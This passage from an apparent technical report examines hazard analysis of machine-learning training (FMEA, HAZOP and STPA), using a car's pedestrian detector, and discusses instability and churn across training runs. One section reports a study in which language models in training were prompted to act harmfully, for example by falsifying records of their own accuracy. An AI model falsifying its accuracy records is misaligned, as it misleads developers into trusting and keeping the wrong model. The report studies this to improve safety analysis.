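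**Augmentation.** Developers often add altered copies of their training images, such as rotated or darkened ones. Pereira and Thomas assign this to data management and warn against unrealistic copies, while ISO/IEC discuss it among the methods of robust learning. Whether the copies belong to the dataset or to training depends on when they are made. If developers make them once and store them, they are part of the dataset and a reviewer can inspect them. Many training programs instead alter the images at random in each pass. With 400,000 images and 30 passes, this produces up to 12 million versions that nobody stores or inspects. These belong to training because they depend on the program's settings and random seed. One possible failure is that the program darkens an image so much that the pedestrian disappears but the label is still 1.

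If a detector is too large or too slow for the car's computer, developers can compress it by rounding its parameters to fewer digits, removing the less important ones, or training a smaller model to imitate it. ISO/IEC call for a careful analysis of the performance that may be lost. Pereira and Thomas place the adaptation to a weaker computer under deployment, and ECSS distinguishes the "trained model" from the "inference model" that results from adapting it. For a hazard analysis, compression that changes the parameters belongs to training, so the training phase ends with the parameters that the car will use. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.500 and a pedestrian scores 0.503 before rounding and 0.498 after it. The detector now misses the pedestrian, but a validation score computed before the rounding does not include that miss. Translating unchanged parameters into machine code is ordinary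 software engineering, and ISO/IEC consider existing safety methods suitable for it.

**Learning after deployment.** If the manufacturer collects images from its cars, retrains the detector and releases a new version, it repeats the training phase and must repeat the analysis. If each car instead adjusts its own parameters on the road, the training phase never ends. Each car may then have a different detector, so testing one is not enough to assess the others. Pereira and Thomas describe a vehicle that keeps learning while operating only in the dark and gradually performs worse in daylight. ISO/IEC's example classification allows learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on a safety function, which would exclude the braking detector.

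### Harm while training runs

The failures listed so far cause harm after training, when the car is on the road. Some training can also cause harm while it is running. The pedestrian detector poses no such danger, because it learns from stored images and its outputs control nothing during training. For such models, ECSS's assumption that training has no safety-relevant aspects is reasonable if it refers only to the training run.

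The danger is greatest in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards based on their effects. ISO/IEC warn about systems that try random settings while controlling a dangerous process. For models with internet access, Gipiškis and colleagues list restricting that access as a possible safeguard. Otherwise, a partly trained model might overload other organizations' websites or post harmful content.

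*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) studied language models that learn to program by writing code, which a computer runs to calculate the reward. The researchers wrote 108 prompts that gave the models a motive or an instruction to do harm, for example by falsifying the record of their own accuracy. One-third of the prompts supplied only background information. With these prompts, the worst of eight models did something harmful in 74.4% of cases, and the other seven did so in 3.3% to 29.2%. A case counted if at least one harmful action occurred at any time during training. Because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke harmful actions, the figures do not show how often such actions occur in ordinary training.

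Harm during training needs a separate list from harm after deployment, because it threatens different people and calls for different safeguards. Disconnecting a machine during a training run protects the workers near it, but not a pedestrian whom the deployed model might endanger years later. One event can belong on both lists. For example, a model that falsifies its accuracy record immediately interferes with the developers' computers and may also lead them to keep the wrong model.

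### Models that someone else pretrained

Many firms take a model that another organization has already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on their own examples, rather than starting from random parameters. For large language models, pretraining gives the model a general understanding of text and fine-tuning specializes it for particular tasks, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), guidance from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The guidance counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer.

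Suppose the carmaker buys a network pretrained on general photographs and fine-tunes it on its 400,000 images. Training now has two phases, one owned by the supplier and one by the carmaker. The carmaker's phase starts with two inputs, its dataset and the supplier's parameters, and the analyst has to examine both. The analyst can ask the supplier which data it used, how many times it ran the training, how it chose the version it sold, and whether it will announce changes. A new version from the supplier is a new input, so the carmaker has to fine-tune and analyse again even if its own data and program have not changed.

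Fine-tuning adds failure modes of its own. Gipiškis and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new tasks. The purchased network might lose some of its ability to recognize people in wheelchairs, for example, if few of the carmaker's images show them. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on harmless data can also weaken the supplier's safety training, so that the model produces harmful outputs more often. And a fine-tuned model can acquire abilities that its original developer did not anticipate. In each case the purchased model and the new data may both be acceptable on their own, so the analyst needs tests of the fine-tuned model as well as evidence about both.

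The retraining test also covers less for a fine-tuned model than for one trained from scratch. The carmaker can repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds, but all those runs start from the same purchased parameters, as they did in Ginjala and colleagues' speech-recognition experiment. If a weakness comes from the supplier's choice of pretraining run, every fine-tuned detector may inherit it, and the carmaker could wrongly conclude from the test that training is not the cause. Fine-tuning a second supplier's network on the same images can help expose such a weakness, although the two networks will differ in much more than their seeds.

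Some firms use a purchased model without changing its parameters. Alt and colleagues still count them as developers if they configure the model for a specific use, for instance with written instructions. If such a firm compares several suppliers' models on validation data or sets a threshold, it makes the same selection decisions as the developers of the braking detector, and its analysis should include them. The firm cannot examine the supplier's training, but for that part it can start from ECSS's failure modes, which it can apply without knowing how the model was trained.

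## Analysing the training steps with FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

After marking off the training phase, an analyst needs a way to search it for failures and decide which ones the developers should deal with first. Safety engineers have adapted three established methods for this. In a process FMEA, they ask how each step of a project could go wrong. In a HAZOP, they apply guide words such as "less" or "wrong" to each step. In STPA, they treat people and programs as controllers and look for decisions that can lead to a hazard.

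All three methods start from hazards already identified for the whole system. For the pedestrian detector, these are H1 (the car does not brake for a pedestrian) and H2 (the car brakes without cause).

### A process FMEA for machine learning

Process FMEA comes from manufacturing, where an engineer might ask what happens if a robot welds a seam at too low a temperature. Two standards documents point towards a similar analysis for training. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods for modelling faults. Annex D of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that a road vehicle can cause without any malfunction, describes an analysis of the offline training process. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues argue in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025) that neither document gives developers enough guidance on how to do this, and they propose the ML FMEA. They work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving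 vehicle developer, and TÜV Rheinland, a certification firm.

The ML FMEA divides a project into eleven steps:

1. Specify which data the model will need
2. Gather the data
3. Bring the data together in one store
4. Check the quality of the data
5. Clean and convert the data for training
6. Train the model
7. Tune its settings
8. Study its performance and errors
9. Install it in the product
10. Confirm its performance on unseen data
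11. Learn from its performance in use

For the pedestrian detector, the training phase consists of steps 6 to 8 and the part of step 9 in which developers compress the detector to fit the car's computer. Step 10 mainly consists of scoring the detector on unseen data, so it is closer to test-set evaluation than to safety validation.

For each step, Schmitt and colleagues list possible failures and pair them with known good practice. These are their entries for training and tuning.

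| Step | Failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Train model | Overfitting or underfitting | Cross-validation |
| Train model | Wrong choice of algorithm | Automated search for good hyperparameters |
| Train model | Poor parameter configuration | Monitoring loss and accuracy during training |
| Tune model | Poor hyperparameter settings | Systematic search |
| Tune model | Irrelevant or redundant input features | Feature selection |
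| Tune model | Lack of proper evaluation | A separate validation set |

Some of the pairs don't fit well. For example, a search over learning rates won't fix a wrong choice of model type. Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a recording of a public presentation by the same authors later in 2025, gives better advice. It suggests that the team understand the problem, document the characteristics of its data, and train two or three kinds of model for comparison.

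None of the six entries covers instability. A team using the table only as a checklist could tick every line and still ship detector B from the earlier example, which met the overall limit of 1 miss in 100 but missed 30% of people in dark clothing at night. The entries are starting points that the team has to rewrite for its own model.

### One completed row

The ML FMEA keeps most of the columns of an ordinary process FMEA. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 is the worst. The detection rating describes how likely the team is to catch the failure before it does harm, so a high rating means the team will probably miss it. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN).

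A row for detector B might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Train model |
| Failure mode | Training produces a detector that misses more than 10% of people in dark clothing at night |
| Effect on the car | H1: the car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Severity | 9 |
| Cause | Such images are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss, and the result depends on the random seed |
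| Occurrence | 4 |
| Current control | The team counts all misses on the 10,000 validation encounters |
| Detection | 7 |
| RPN | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Recommended action | Count the misses in dark clothing at night separately, and reject any detector above 10% |
| Detection after the action | 3 |
| New RPN | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 |

The recommended action changes only the detection rating. The team is now more likely to reject a bad detector, but training produces bad detectors as often as before, and one in a car would be just as dangerous. To lower the occurrence rating, the developers would have to change the training, for example by giving the night images more weight in the loss.

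The team cannot work out severity from the training process. In its presentation, Torc explained that severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole system. Torc also said that a process FMEA does not replace the formal hazard and risk analysis that safety standards require, and that a safety assessor would not be happy with a team that skipped that analysis.

The best argument given for analysing each step is an example from the same presentation. When a model performs badly, an analyst may simply recommend better training data. But the team may already have the right images, and the labellers may have repeatedly made the same mistake. An analyst who examines each step may find the labelling error, whereas one who looks only at the finished model may send the team to collect images it does not need.

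### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure how much worse one is than another. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplying the ratings treats them as if they were measurements.

Very different failures can therefore get the same number. A failure with severity 4, occurrence 9 and detection 7 also has an RPN of 252. This might be a frequent overnight crash of the training program that delays the team by a day. By RPN alone, the team would have no reason to deal with the danger to pedestrians first.

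The ranking can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale values. Suppose another failure has ratings of 8, 8 and 4, which gives an RPN of 256 and puts it just ahead of the row for detector B, at 252. If the designers of the detection scale had assigned 8 instead of 7 to the control in that row, its RPN would be 288 and the order would be reversed, even though neither failure had changed.

The fall in RPN from 252 to 108 also does not measure how much safer the car has become. Suppose the original check catches 40% of bad detectors and the new one catches 90%. The share that escapes then falls by a factor of six, from 60% to 10%, while the RPN falls by a factor of only 2.3. With other catch rates, the RPN could fall by a larger factor than the share that escapes.

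In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the US and the German car industry association VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority. Under Action Priority, the team looks up its combination of ratings in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* attributes the change to documented mathematical problems with the RPN. The software company itemis explains that the publishers made the change because very different risks can have the same RPN.

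The designers of a lookup table can give severity more influence than multiplication does, although the ratings are still not measurements. They could keep a failure with severity 9 and occurrence 4 at high priority even after its detection rating improves from 7 to 3. That improvement lowers the RPN from 252 to 108, and a team that watched only the RPN might consider the problem largely solved.

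The 2025 ML FMEA template still has an RPN column, although the handbook dropped RPN in 2019. A team can replace that column with Action Priority and use the rest of the template.

### Where an occurrence rating could come from

Occurrence is the hardest of the three ratings to justify for training. A factory repeats a process thousands of times, so engineers can count the faulty parts. The developers of the pedestrian detector may train twenty candidates, keep one, and install it in 100,000 cars. If that detector is faulty, every car has the same fault. Engineers therefore have to rate occurrence for a training step by the chance that the chosen model is faulty, rather than by the share of cars with the fault.

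Tables of software failure rates will not help in analysing the training steps. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) states, in its discussion of a related method, that no reliable failure probabilities are available for software, so risk usually cannot be estimated quantitatively.

The occurrence rating should describe how often training produces a detector with the defect. The model's error rate on the validation set is not a substitute, because it describes how often a particular detector fails. Detectors A and B had the same error rate, yet only B had the dangerous weakness at night. The quality engineer Ranjith (2026) makes a related complaint that most medical device companies still use FMEA methods designed for deterministic hardware failures, although AI failures depend on context and are often silent.

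Studies of real faults can at least show what kinds of mistakes developers make. The best-known early one is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* by Humbatova and colleagues (2020). They examined 1,059 items from public code repositories and a programmers' question-and-answer site, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and sorted the faults into categories, including training. In a follow-up survey of 21 developers, at least half had experienced each of 13 fault types, out of the 15 they were asked about.

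Such a catalogue helps a team check its list of failure modes, but the team cannot derive an occurrence rating from it, because the researchers counted faults and not the training runs that went well. Programmers are also more likely to ask for help with a program that crashes than with one that produces detector B without an error message.

The retraining test gives a more direct estimate. In the earlier example with five seeds, two of the detectors exceed the 10% limit in the completed row, which suggests that training produces the defect about 40% of the time. With only five runs, however, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 5% to 85%, which is wide enough to support almost any rating.

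A reasonable compromise is to record the evidence next to each occurrence rating. A 4 based on the team's judgement and a 4 based on finding the defect in 1 of 30 runs look the same in the template, but an assessor should treat them very differently. If there is no evidence, the team can assume a high occurrence rating and check whether the priority changes. If it does not, the team does not need to argue about the number.

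*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the traditional rating criteria caused ambiguities when teams applied them to machine learning, and introduces criteria tailored to it. Clearer criteria should help two teams give the same failure the same rating, but they cannot make up for missing data on how often the failure happens.

### Guide words for the training steps

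HAZOP started in the chemical industry in the 1970s. A team of specialists divides a plant into parts, called nodes, and combines each node's attributes with guide words. For example, the guide word "less" and the attribute "flow" give "less flow", and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and how to prevent it. The guide words make the team consider deviations that nobody would have thought of unprompted.

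*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems that contain machine learning. It analyses such a system at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the model, and the inside of the model. A problem at either of the two lower levels is a "latent hazard", because it cannot injure anyone until it affects the hardware. The paper's example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

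For the life-cycle level, they redefined some of the traditional guide words and added new ones. The meanings in the following table are theirs, and the examples apply the words to the pedestrian detector.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example from the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The training program loads only some of a purchased network's parameters and starts the rest at random values |
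| Less | A smaller amount of data | The program skips a damaged folder and trains on 300,000 images instead of 400,000 |
| More | A larger amount of data | The program reads the daytime images twice, so night images have less influence |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | A developer enters a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 |
| Invalid | Invalid data, possibly in conflict with other components | Training uses pixel values from 0 to 1, but the car's camera supplies values from 0 to 255 |
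| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | The program crops the images and cuts off pedestrians at the edge |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has altered the data | An intruder changes some of the labels |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | A distant figure could be a pedestrian or a signpost |

The last example belongs to data preparation under the rule for borderline items, because the developers would need different data to correct it. They could fix most of the others by retraining with the same images.

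The table shows that guide words help the analyst find failures but not decide what to do next. "Part of" leads quickly to a failure that is easy to overlook, since a program that loads half of a purchased network may run without any error message. In their analysis of hyperparameter settings, Qi and colleagues combine "wrong" with "setting" to obtain the latent hazard "inappropriate hyperparameter". They give two causes, a user's mistake and an unsuitable hyperparameter, and suggest a sanity check for one and continued monitoring for the other. The second cause largely restates the hazard. To make the row useful, the analyst has to name the setting, give its acceptable range, and trace the effect on the detector to H1 or H2.

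Tracing an effect between levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the life-cycle level might explain "no action" by the robot. They admit that the choice of words is quite subjective and that experts may use different words for the same cause, in which case the match fails. They also sketch a network of probabilities to link the levels, but its numbers are only illustrative and they leave its practical use as an open challenge.

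A deeper limitation is that HAZOP assumes problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Nothing deviated when the developers trained detector B. They used the right images, the intended learning rate and a working program, and the seed was as good as any other. A team could apply every guide word to every setting and find nothing wrong.

The team can address this by writing down an intention for the result as well as for the settings. If the intention is that every training run should produce a detector that misses at most 10% of people in dark clothing at night, detector B deviates from it, and the team has something to investigate. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of, which is also why developers can't write a complete specification.

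### Training as a control loop

STPA assumes that accidents happen when a system lacks adequate control, even if all of its parts work as designed, so the analysis does not require anything to deviate or break. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the method in four steps. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out what circumstances could lead to them.

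In each loop, a controller, which can be a person, an organization or a program, controls a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a "process model", which is its representation of the state of the process. This could be a thermostat's temperature reading or a developer's set of beliefs about the detector.

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) includes such a loop for tuning a model. Their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, had built a system to read managers' weekly reports and flag risks that affect several customers. The pedestrian detector has a similar loop.

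| Element | Crombie and Byrne's system | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Model developer | Development team |
| Control action | Sets the criteria for tuning | Chooses the settings, stops training, selects a detector |
| Controlled process | Model tuning | Training and tuning of twenty candidates |
| Feedback | Training results | Total misses on the validation encounters |
| Process model | The false-positive rate the model has achieved | The belief that the detector with the fewest misses is the safest |

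A smaller loop runs inside this one. The training program adjusts the parameters and gets the average loss as feedback. Neither loop includes feedback from the road, so an error that affects neither the loss nor the total number of misses can go undetected in both.

Few analysts have looked at training in this way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed applications of STPA to systems that learn. The search returned 144 papers, of which 31 met the survey's criteria. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two, both on autonomous vehicles, also modelled its development.

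Qi, Dong and colleagues therefore propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing, training and evaluating the model, and for the layers inside the network. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning. Unlike the pedestrian detector, the braking model decides when to brake, and it learns from rewards and penalties in a simulator.

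STPA defines four types of unsafe control action: the controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues for too long or stops too soon. DeepSTPA subdivides the cases in which an action itself causes the hazard, using the words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" from the earlier HAZOP. Two of its examples concern the developers of the braking system.

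### An incomplete reward function

A reward function gives the model a number for each outcome in the simulator, and the model learns to collect as much reward as possible. In DeepSTPA's first example, a developer neglects a secondary goal when designing the function. Qi, Dong and colleagues give no numbers for this example, but a small calculation shows how it can lead to a hazard.

Suppose the developers forget H2 and give the model a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian and no penalty for any other outcome. A model that brakes all the time never hits a pedestrian, so it achieves the best possible score, but on a real road the driver behind would soon run into it.

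The obvious correction is a penalty c for braking without cause. Assume that the model estimates a probability p that a pedestrian is in the way, and that braking always prevents the collision. If the model brakes, its expected penalty is c × (1 − p). If it does not, the expected penalty is 100 × p. It should therefore brake when

100p > c(1 − p), or p > c / (100 + c).

With c = 1, the model brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 1%. Raising c to 25 raises that threshold to 20%. By choosing c, the developers decide how much danger to pedestrians to accept in order to avoid unnecessary braking, though they may think of it as a technical detail. Someone therefore needs to justify the size of the missing term as well as add it.

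In STPA, the analyst writes the unsafe control action as a full sentence: the developers provide a reward function without a penalty for needless braking, although the car will drive in traffic, and this leads to H2. The analyst then asks why the developers might do this without noticing. Their requirement may have mentioned only pedestrians. The simulator may contain no cars behind the test vehicle. Their evaluation may count only collisions with pedestrians, in which case a model that always brakes gets a perfect result.

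Each explanation suggests a different correction, but more training would not help in any of these cases because the model has learned exactly what the developers rewarded. An analyst who looks only for poor performance can therefore miss the problem.

The pedestrian detector's loss function plays the same role as a reward function. A loss that gives a child five metres away the same weight as an adult at the end of the street is incomplete in the same way. The first version of the ML FMEA had no separate step for designing loss or reward functions. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues have since added a step for constructing "ground truth or reward signals", and a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at the system level.

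### A wrong hyperparameter setting

DeepSTPA's second example is a developer who chooses a wrong hyperparameter. Some wrong settings are easy to notice. For example, a model might have a single parameter θ whose best value is 0.5 and whose loss is 50(θ − 0.5)². The gradient is 100(θ − 0.5), so each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − 100η. With η = 0.001, the distance shrinks by 10% at each step. With η = 0.025, the factor is −1.5, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the best value and gets further away each time. The loss grows, and any developer watching will stop the run.

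The dangerous settings are those that leave the overall result looking normal. Suppose the team compares two numbers of passes through the training images.

| Passes | Misses in all 10,000 validation encounters | Misses among 200 people in dark clothing at night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 60 |
| 30 | 82 | 12 |

The team sees only the totals and chooses 10 passes. In this illustration, the detector has learned the common daytime images by then but not the rare night ones. The unsafe control action is that the developers stop training after 10 passes when their report shows only total misses, which leads to H1. Its type is a control action stopped too soon.

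The analyst can now go around the loop and look for explanations:

- **Feedback:** the report combines day and night into one number.
- **Process model:** the developers believe that two detectors with similar totals are equally safe.
- **Decision rule:** company policy is to keep the candidate with the fewest misses, even if the difference is only two.
- **Execution:** the developers ask for 30 passes, but the computer reaches its time limit after 10 and saves whatever it has.

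An analyst who considers only people's decisions can easily miss the last explanation, because the developers decided correctly. Crombie and Byrne list 21 possible interaction failures, including several in which a correct command is lost or carried out badly.

DeepSTPA also analyses the layers within the network. One example is a convolutional layer, which scans an image through a small window. If the window or its steps are too large, the layer may extract too little information. Analysis at this level of detail depends on specialist knowledge, and Qi, Dong and colleagues say that a more complete list of causes would need experts in reinforcement learning. Some of the causes they do list, such as inadequate generalization, are broad problems, and an analyst would still have to find out what produced them in the particular model.

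### Cost, coverage and blind spots

A process FMEA takes more effort the more rows it has. VDA considers FMEA for software laborious and recommends a highly expert, interdisciplinary team. For the ML FMEA, a prefilled template reduces the initial work and gives developers and safety assessors a common vocabulary. Torc's speakers regard this vocabulary as one of the main benefits, because in their experience the two groups often misunderstand each other.

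STPA can produce a lot of material. Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control loops in their text-reading system, which used two existing types of language model. From these loops they derived 155 scenarios, or about 12 per loop: 69 involving unsafe control actions and 86 others. They also proposed more than 100 mitigations. Someone has to decide which of these matter, and STPA has no built-in ranking like the ratings in an FMEA.

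Rismani and colleagues' case studies give an idea of the time that an analyst needs just to understand a system. They applied STPA to three:

- a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement-learning system in Canada that chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes
- image generators that artists use to make storyboards

For the sepsis model, the lead author held one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. The analysis of the image generators involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

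The researchers concluded that the main concepts and steps of STPA apply to AI but need to be adapted differently for different kinds of models. They turned their experience into a guideline, the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They report that it helps analysts find hazards that build up from several separate problems, recognize social factors, connect each harm with the people who could prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards. Connecting harms with those people is useful for training, where the team that writes the requirements may never meet the team that chooses the loss function.

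HAZOP is probably between the other two in difficulty. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, citing an earlier comparison on emergency braking, consider it easier to conduct and communicate than STPA. Their own version saves effort by assuming that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so an analyst may stop before examining the model's internals if all the hazards found so far have mitigations. Stopping early is sensible for a robot that can stop and wait when it is uncertain, but it could miss a weakness in a car's detector if the team overestimates a safeguard elsewhere in the car.

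| Method | Works best for | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process FMEA | Known mistakes in individual steps, and deciding which to fix first | Failures that nobody has listed, and problems that arise between steps |
| HAZOP with life-cycle guide words | Wrong, missing or excessive inputs and settings | Bad results from a process that went as intended |
| STPA with training loops | Missing feedback, mistaken beliefs and poor decision rules | Mechanisms inside training that the analyst has not drawn |

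A team using process FMEA will catch the problem with Detector B if someone has written a row about rare conditions. A HAZOP team probably will not, unless it has stated an intention for night-time results. An analyst using STPA has a good chance of noticing that the developers receive only one total and cannot tell a safe detector from a dangerous one. But STPA does not identify dark clothing as the condition to worry about. The team needs knowledge of the road, or measurements, to find that out.

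VDA points out that FMEA can cover only the systems and functions that the analysts know about at the time. HAZOP's guide words and STPA's control diagram have the same limit. Opaque models make this worse, because the team may not know why a detector fails and therefore what else might make it fail.

The methods can be combined, and VDA says this is often best. The ML FMEA template already uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". A small team could start with STPA for the whole car to find the hazards and the most important feedback, apply guide words to the steps where the developers make choices, and record the results in an FMEA table with an owner for each action. Doing a full analysis with each of the three methods would take three times the work and mostly repeat the same findings.

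### Evidence that the methods work

There is little evidence that any of these methods makes a trained model safer. Qi, Dong and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on the braking system, using an existing STPA study as the baseline. They rated each method on six attributes. They judged that ordinary STPA identifies hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA raises time, cost and difficulty from "low" to "high".

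These are the authors' qualitative ratings of their own method. They did not ask independent analysts to try both methods, or measure the hours that each took. The authors call the result unsurprising, and more coverage is close to inevitable, because an analyst who draws more loops will find more control actions that could be unsafe. The comparison does show that an analyst who models only the car in operation cannot find an error in the reward function by examining the loops, since the loop that contains it is not in the diagram. It does not show how many of the additional findings would have led to accidents.

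The original ML FMEA paper describes a concept and leaves the proof of concept to future work. In the presentation later in 2025, Torc said it had been applying the method to one of its models for several months. *The ML FMEA in Action* followed in April 2026, with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Its summary calls the method "proven" and "practice-driven", but the applications illustrate the two new steps, and the summary gives no figures for failures found, failures missed or accidents avoided.

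Rismani and colleagues' test of STPA on AI development is the most detailed among these studies, because they worked with real projects and spent months on one of them. However, they set out to learn how the steps translate to AI and what those steps offer an analyst, not whether another method would have found more. The people who wrote the guideline also carried out the analyses, and a pilot study served mainly to improve the guideline's wording.

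A more convincing trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant twenty known defects in a training project, such as an incomplete loss function, a time limit that cuts training short and a report that hides night-time misses, and give the project to several teams. Some teams would use one of the methods and others an ordinary review for the same number of hours, and the researchers would count the defects each team found and the false alarms it raised. They would still learn little about defects that nobody knows how to plant, but they would learn whether a team gets more from filling in the table than from spending the same hours training and testing a few more detectors.

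## Instability across training runs

Engineers use the word "instability" for three different problems, so a team that trains and tests a few more detectors needs to know which problems it is looking for.

A training run can go wrong visibly while it is under way, when the loss jumps or keeps growing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model. At the largest size, 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had sudden spikes in the loss and finished with lower accuracy than the others. Statistics of their parameters looked abnormal long before their scores fell. But reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which was too late to stop a bad run early.

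Several runs can also finish normally and still produce different models, as the runs behind detectors A and B did. Loss curves do not show this difference. This is the problem an analyst of the training phase is most likely to overlook, so it makes sense to reserve the word "instability" for it.

Finally, a finished model's output can change sharply when its input changes slightly, for example when a little camera noise lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.2. Developers can check a single detector for this lack of robustness.

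### Why identical runs end differently

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists what can differ between runs of the same program on the same data: the initial parameters, the order of the examples, random alterations of the images, dropout, and low-level arithmetic. The random seed controls the first four but not necessarily the arithmetic. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Because computers round after each addition, the order affects the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable variation between runs of MiniGo, a program that learns to play Go, even with a fixed seed.

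A model with one parameter shows how such a small difference can grow. Let its loss be (θ² − 1)², which is zero at both θ = 1 and θ = −1. The gradient is 4θ(θ² − 1), so near θ = 0 an update with learning rate 0.05 multiplies θ by about 1.2. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 reach about 0.52 and −0.52 after 35 updates, then settle at 1 and −1. Both runs end with zero loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

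Large networks can be just as sensitive. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same seed but multiplied a single parameter in one of each pair by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes through the data, the two classifiers disagreed on an average of 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with different seeds.

This helps explain what earlier researchers found when they tried to divide the variation among its causes. Pham and colleagues (2020) separated algorithmic causes, such as random initial parameters, from hardware and software causes. Zhuang and colleagues (2022) concluded that removing the randomness from one component does little to reduce the total, according to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026). In Jordan's experiments, changing only the initial parameters, only the data order or only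 the image alterations produced about as much spread as changing all three when training lasted at least 32 passes. In shorter runs, each cause contributed only part of the spread, so a team that fine-tunes a purchased model for a few passes should vary everything at once.

Training settings also affect how much results vary between runs. Jordan worsened the training in two separate ways, each of which lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Leaving out the random image alterations produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as discarding 80% of the training images.

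### Churn and the retrained detector

Churn is the share of inputs on which two models trained for the same task give different outputs. Suppose two training runs produce pedestrian detectors that each miss 100 of the 10,000 validation encounters, and 40 of those misses are the same. Counting each output as a detection or a miss, the detectors differ on 120 encounters, so churn is 1.2%.

| | Second detector reports the pedestrian | Second detector misses |
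|---|---|---|
| First detector reports the pedestrian | 9,840 | 60 |
| First detector misses | 60 | 40 |

The detectors have identical scores but disagree on 120 encounters, a churn of 1.2%. If two detectors miss m₁ and m₂ of n encounters and share s misses, their churn is (m₁ + m₂ − 2s)/n. With 100 misses each, these detectors' churn could range from 0 to 2%. If the misses were random, the detectors would share only about one, so 40 shared misses show that some encounters are hard for both.

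Suppose the carmaker has installed the first detector, retrains it a year later with a few new images, and gets the second. The miss rate is still 1%, but the new detector misses 60 pedestrians the old one would have detected. If engineers had adjusted a radar to compensate for the old detector's weaknesses, it may not cover the new misses. Safe driving with the old version is also weaker evidence that the new one is safe. A team that retests only the 100 encounters the old detector missed will find 60 fixed and no new failures. It has to rerun the encounters the old detector handled correctly to find the 60 new misses.

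Some churn is normal, and Jordan gives a short proof of a result by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that relates it to the error rate. The proof assumes calibration across runs, meaning that if 70% of runs label an image as containing a pedestrian, then 70% of such images contain one. A randomly chosen run is wrong about such an image with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Two runs disagree about it with the same probability, because one must answer yes and the other no. Averaged over all images, expected churn equals the error rate. Jordan's classifiers roughly fit this, with 5.19% churn after 128 passes and an error rate of about 5.6% after 64.

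Comparing churn with the error rate requires a representative mixture of images with and without pedestrians, so the comparison does not apply to the 10,000 validation encounters, which all contain a pedestrian. On a suitable mixture, a developer should expect churn close to the error rate, and churn far above it is a reason to investigate. Even the expected level of churn can include dangerous changes.

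### How much of the spread is luck

Jordan argues that most of the variation in test scores is harmless. In the main experiment, Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times at each of several durations on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 passes through the training data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split that set into halves, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, which suggests their good scores were almost entirely luck with the particular photographs.

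The reason is that the runs made nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get photograph i wrong. If a mistake on one photograph reveals nothing about mistakes on the others, the test error over n photographs varies between runs with variance

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

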